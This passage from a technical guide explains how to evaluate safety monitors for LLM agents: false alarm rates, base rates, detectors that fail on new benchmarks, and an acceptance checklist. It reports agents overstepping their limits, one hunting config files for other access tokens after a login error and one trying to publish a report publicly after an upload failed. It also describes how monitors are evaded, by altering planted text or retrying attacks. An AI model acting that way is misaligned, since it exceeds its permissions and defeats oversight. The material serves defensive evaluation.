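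Running the same legitimate tasks with and without the monitor directly measures how much it lowers the success rate. If 30 of 500 tasks fail only with the monitor and 20 fail only without it, the net loss is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8. With 2,000 tasks in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to a loss of between 0.6 and 3.4 points.

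The result also depends on how the operator scores a finished task. Gurram scored 306 traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. A crude text match marked 63.4% of them correct, while a strict check of the calls, their effects and the reported values marked 5.6% correct. A text match that loose could easily hide the harm a monitor does.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 tasks, of which 10 contain an attack. With the rates from the replay of the generic rules, 70.1% detection and 29.3% benign firing, the monitor produces

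true alarms = 10 × 0.701 ≈ 7

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.293 ≈ 2,927

Only 0.24% of the alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, someone would spend about 98 hours finding seven attacks.

In general, if π is the share of runs with an attack, D the detection rate and F the benign firing rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

For half of the alarms to be real, F must equal πD / (1 − π). In this example, that is 0.07%, or about one false alarm per 1,425 legitimate runs.

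| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 7 | 2,927 | 0.24% |
| Perfect detection, same benign firing | 10 | 2,927 | 0.34% |
| Same detection, a tenth of the benign firing | 7 | 293 | 2.3% |
| Same detection, benign firing of 0.07% | 7 | 7 | 50% |

Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagines a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can misfire on only about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits such a detector far more than its detection rate does. Axelsson also expects, based on studies of plant operators, that most people will lose faith in a device when half its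 alarms are false. Requiring only half of the alarms to be real is therefore a low standard for anything that interrupts a person.

An alarm that only triggers a cheap automatic check can fire more often. Acting on alarms pays off when

πDL > (1 − π)FC

where L is the average loss that acting on a true alarm prevents and C is the average cost of a false one. If L is $2,000 and C is $20, the monitor in the example breaks even at a benign firing rate of 7%. If a false alarm ruins $2,000 of work, the break-even rate is 0.07% again.

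*RESCUE* (2026) applies a similar test to monitors for robots. One alarm was tuned to a false alarm rate of 5%, but its rate on new episodes was just over 7% with both robot models. The break-even rates were only 1.01% and 0.45%.

Raising the alarm threshold helps only if real alarms score higher than false ones. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors in four test settings. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms came from safe runs. The scores of these false alarms and the real ones overlapped so much that no cutoff separated them. The share of false alarms would be even higher where attacks are rarer than in those tests.

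### How small errors add up over a run

Many monitors judge each transition separately. If each judgement has a false alarm probability α and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K transitions is

1 − (1 − α)^K

If α = 0.5% and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% in a run of 40 transitions and 39% in a run of 100. To keep that chance at 0.07% for a run of 40, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one transition in 57,000.

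In practice, false alarms are rarely independent, because an unusual task tends to contain several unusual steps. Without assuming independence, the false alarm rate for a run of 40 transitions could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20%. The operator should therefore count the runs that contain a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly defines false alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

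*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows that a low false-alarm rate per call can still mean a high rate per run. Its detector read a model's internal activations before each call to predict whether the agent was about to leak a secret to another agent. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, it caught 82% of the leaking calls, but halting a run at any alarm would have stopped most harmless runs.

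Adding more checks doesn't solve this by itself. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) proves a limit for monitors that raise an alarm when any step is flagged. The detection rate for a run is at most the sum of the false alarm rates per step plus the sum of the total variation distances between harmless and attacked steps. If all 40 steps look the same in both kinds of run, those distances are zero, and a monitor with a false alarm rate of α = 0.5% per step can detect at most 20% of attacks.

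### Rare attacks, unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included normal traces, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests.

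The training data came from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web, coding and medicine. It includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that share some surface features with attacks. The second benchmark uses 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign runs from AgentDojo.

They trained five detectors on AgentDrift:

- a behavioural score, based on features such as the length of the run and of the tool results
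- a combined score, which also counts how often the agent calls each tool
- a small neural network that reads the sequence of tools along with the behavioural features
- a second network that reads numerical representations of whole steps
- a word-frequency model that reads the full text

They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not adjust it afterward. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The model reads the request and the tool calls but not the tool results, and a run is flagged if the model flags any step.

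An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the precision column assumes that 2% of runs contain an attack.

| Detector | AUROC, AgentDrift | Harmless runs flagged, AgentDrift | Precision, AgentDrift | AUROC, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural score | 0.830 | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.482 |
| Combined score | 0.879 | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.473 |
| Tool-sequence network | 0.936 | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.513 |
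| Step network | 0.998 | 0.1% | – | 0.481 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.999 | 0% | 100% | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.934 |

The combined score has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it gives about 12 false alarms for every real one. At one attack in 1,000 runs, as in the earlier example, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives, so its precision also depends on the mix of harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

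To simulate unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names during testing. With every name hidden, the tool-sequence network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and it flagged 73.7% of harmless runs instead of 4.5%. Once about half the calls used hidden tools, the network ranked runs less accurately than the behavioural score, which ignores tool names. The network's training data had contained no unknown tools. For the version trained with "unknown" markers, AUROC fell only to 0.794, and it flagged 5% to 7% of harmless runs.

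A detector's threshold can stop working even when the detector still ranks runs well. When Abbasi and colleagues left each domain and all its tools out of the training data in turn, the step network's AUROC stayed above 0.90. But in three of the five domains its false alarm rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and in the other two its detection rate fell to 34.5% and 62.0%.

On AgentDojo, none of the five trained detectors did better than chance. The same methods reached an AUROC of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, partly because both benchmarks contain accidental clues. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the benign ones. In AgentDrift, the word-frequency model's strongest sign of a harmless run was the text "2026".

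Only AlignmentCheck performed well on both benchmarks. This may be because it compares actions with the user's request, though Abbasi and colleagues say their study design can't confirm that explanation. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may overstate how well it works. At a 2% attack rate, most of its alarms on AgentDojo would still be false. Only 9.6% would be real with Llama and 32.0% with Sonnet.

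The detectors evaluated finished runs, so these figures don't measure how many attacks a live monitor would prevent. GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs, and newer agents may produce different traces.

### Legitimate work that looks odd

Unusual harmless runs cause many of the false alarms, but a random sample of recorded runs contains few of them. A good test set deliberately adds more, each paired with a similar harmful run for comparison.

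| Legitimate work | Why a monitor might flag it | Harmful counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory coding | Many file reads, repeated tests, a sequence that no earlier run followed | Reading credentials that have nothing to do with the bug |
| Research across many sources | Dozens of unfamiliar sites and fast-growing input | Sending private data to one of the sites |
| Error recovery | Retries, a switch to another tool, a new login | Bypassing the check that failed |
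| A newly installed skill | Tools and scripts without a history | The same skill with a hidden side effect |

Error recovery is especially hard to judge because the same error can lead to a legitimate or an illegitimate response. Anthropic describes one incident in which an agent got a login error and searched configuration files for other access tokens, when it could legitimately have renewed the login through the normal process. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, when it could legitimately have retried the same drive.

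Pairs of similar malicious and safe tasks are valuable because a monitor can't tell them apart by topic. *Trust No Tool* (2026) matches each malicious variant of a task with a similar safe one that restores a missing safeguard, such as a review step. Zhuang and colleagues built AgentTrap's 50 benign tasks from the same sources as its 91 malicious ones. Of the six skill scanners they tried, five each flagged two to seven benign packages. The sixth flagged no benign packages but also missed all 91 malicious ones.

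An operator can build a benign test set as follows:

1. Draw ordinary runs at random from each type of task, including runs that the current monitor flagged. As Yan and colleagues point out, safe runs that passed a monitor may not resemble those it wrongly flags.
2. Add at least 100 runs of each kind of unusual work.
3. Keep the approvals, timestamps and sources of values in the traces.
4. Reserve some tasks and tools that nobody used when tuning the monitor.
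5. Have two people check that each run is harmless. Put failed attacks in a separate class, because the agent behaved well but the trace contains an attacker's text.
6. Measure the firing rate for each kind of run, then weight the rates by how common each kind is in live work.

The last step can change the result considerably. The combined score flagged 19.2% of the harmless AgentDrift test runs, 27% of which were hard negatives. If hard negatives made up 10% of live work, the false alarm rate would be about 14.5%.

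### What a small sample can show

If a monitor raises no alarms in n independent benign runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. The replay by Kekatos and colleagues had 123 benign runs, so even with no false alarms the limit would have been 2.4%, or about 240 false alarms in 10,000 benign runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.07% takes about 4,300 benign runs without an alarm, which is more than most benchmarks contain but feasible in shadow mode.

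Missed attacks are even harder to count because real attacks are scarce. The 17% miss rate for auto mode comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% interval is about 9% to 30%.

Repeated trials of the same scenario add less information than the same number of independent trials. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attack attempts, ten for each of 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.4%, but if repetitions of a scenario always ended the same way, the limit would be about 4%.

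A confidence interval also does not account for changes in the agent. Across the 22 undefended models in AgentDojo's records, the generic rules' benign firing rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%, and their detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%. An operator who switches models should repeat the replay.

### Attackers who adapt

A detection rate measured on old attacks applies to attackers who know nothing about the monitor. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one tested attackers who adapt. They ran a simple test of this kind themselves by changing the length of the planted text. Detection fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the combined score and from 68.2% to zero for the tool-sequence network. They did not check whether the altered text would still hijack an agent.

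In a fair test, one team studies and attacks the monitor, the defenders have time to respond, and the monitor then faces attacks that the defenders have never had access to. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode this way. After the defenders' fixes, auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

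Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 70.1% chance of detection, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five goes unnoticed. Someone who investigates the first alarm could stop the later attempts, but only if false alarms are rare enough that people keep checking alarms.

### Combining monitors

Suppose two monitors each detect 70% of attacks and fire on 5% of legitimate runs. If their errors are independent, the chance that both fire on a legitimate run is 0.05² = 0.25%. If their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

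f² + ρf(1 − f)

where f is the firing rate of each monitor. At ρ = 0.5 it is 2.6%, about ten times as high. The table applies the same correlation to detection.

| The system raises an alarm when | Detection and benign firing, independent | Detection and benign firing, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor fires | 91% and 9.8% | 80.5% and 7.4% |
| Both monitors fire | 49% and 0.25% | 59.5% and 2.6% |

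If 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks and an alarm requires both monitors to fire, 16% of alarms would be real attacks, provided the monitors' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, that share would fall to 2.2%.

Two monitors are likely to give correlated verdicts when they react to the same unusual features. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck's verdicts when run on Llama and on Sonnet had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so running one prompt on two models doesn't produce two independent verdicts. Raghav also found that the activation detector still stopped most harmless runs with a text check added.

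Monitors that use different evidence, such as the origin of a payee and the number of tokens spent, are more likely to make different mistakes. The operator should still run them on the same traces and count how often they fire together, instead of estimating this by multiplying their separate rates.

### Acceptance checklist

These pass marks are suggested starting points for a monitor that can block calls, assuming about one attack in 1,000 runs. An operator should tighten them where a missed attack or a lost task would be especially harmful.

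| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Working rules | Each rule catches its test case, and the monitor misses that case when the rule is off |
| Detection | At least 70% of attacks not used in tuning, at the lower end of a 95% interval |
| Alarms that interrupt a person | No false ones in 4,300 legitimate shadow runs |
| Alarms that trigger an automatic check | At most 5% of legitimate runs, and at most 10% of each kind of unusual work |
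| New tools | The 5% and 10% limits still hold when half the calls use tools absent from the training runs |
| Shadow mode | At least two weeks, with no recurring false alarm left unfixed |
| Completed legitimate work | A loss of at most 3 percentage points, at the upper end of a 95% interval |
| Adaptive attackers | The detection mark still holds on unseen attacks by a team that has studied the monitor |
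| Live blocking | The system refuses every planted test call, and one setting returns it to shadow mode |
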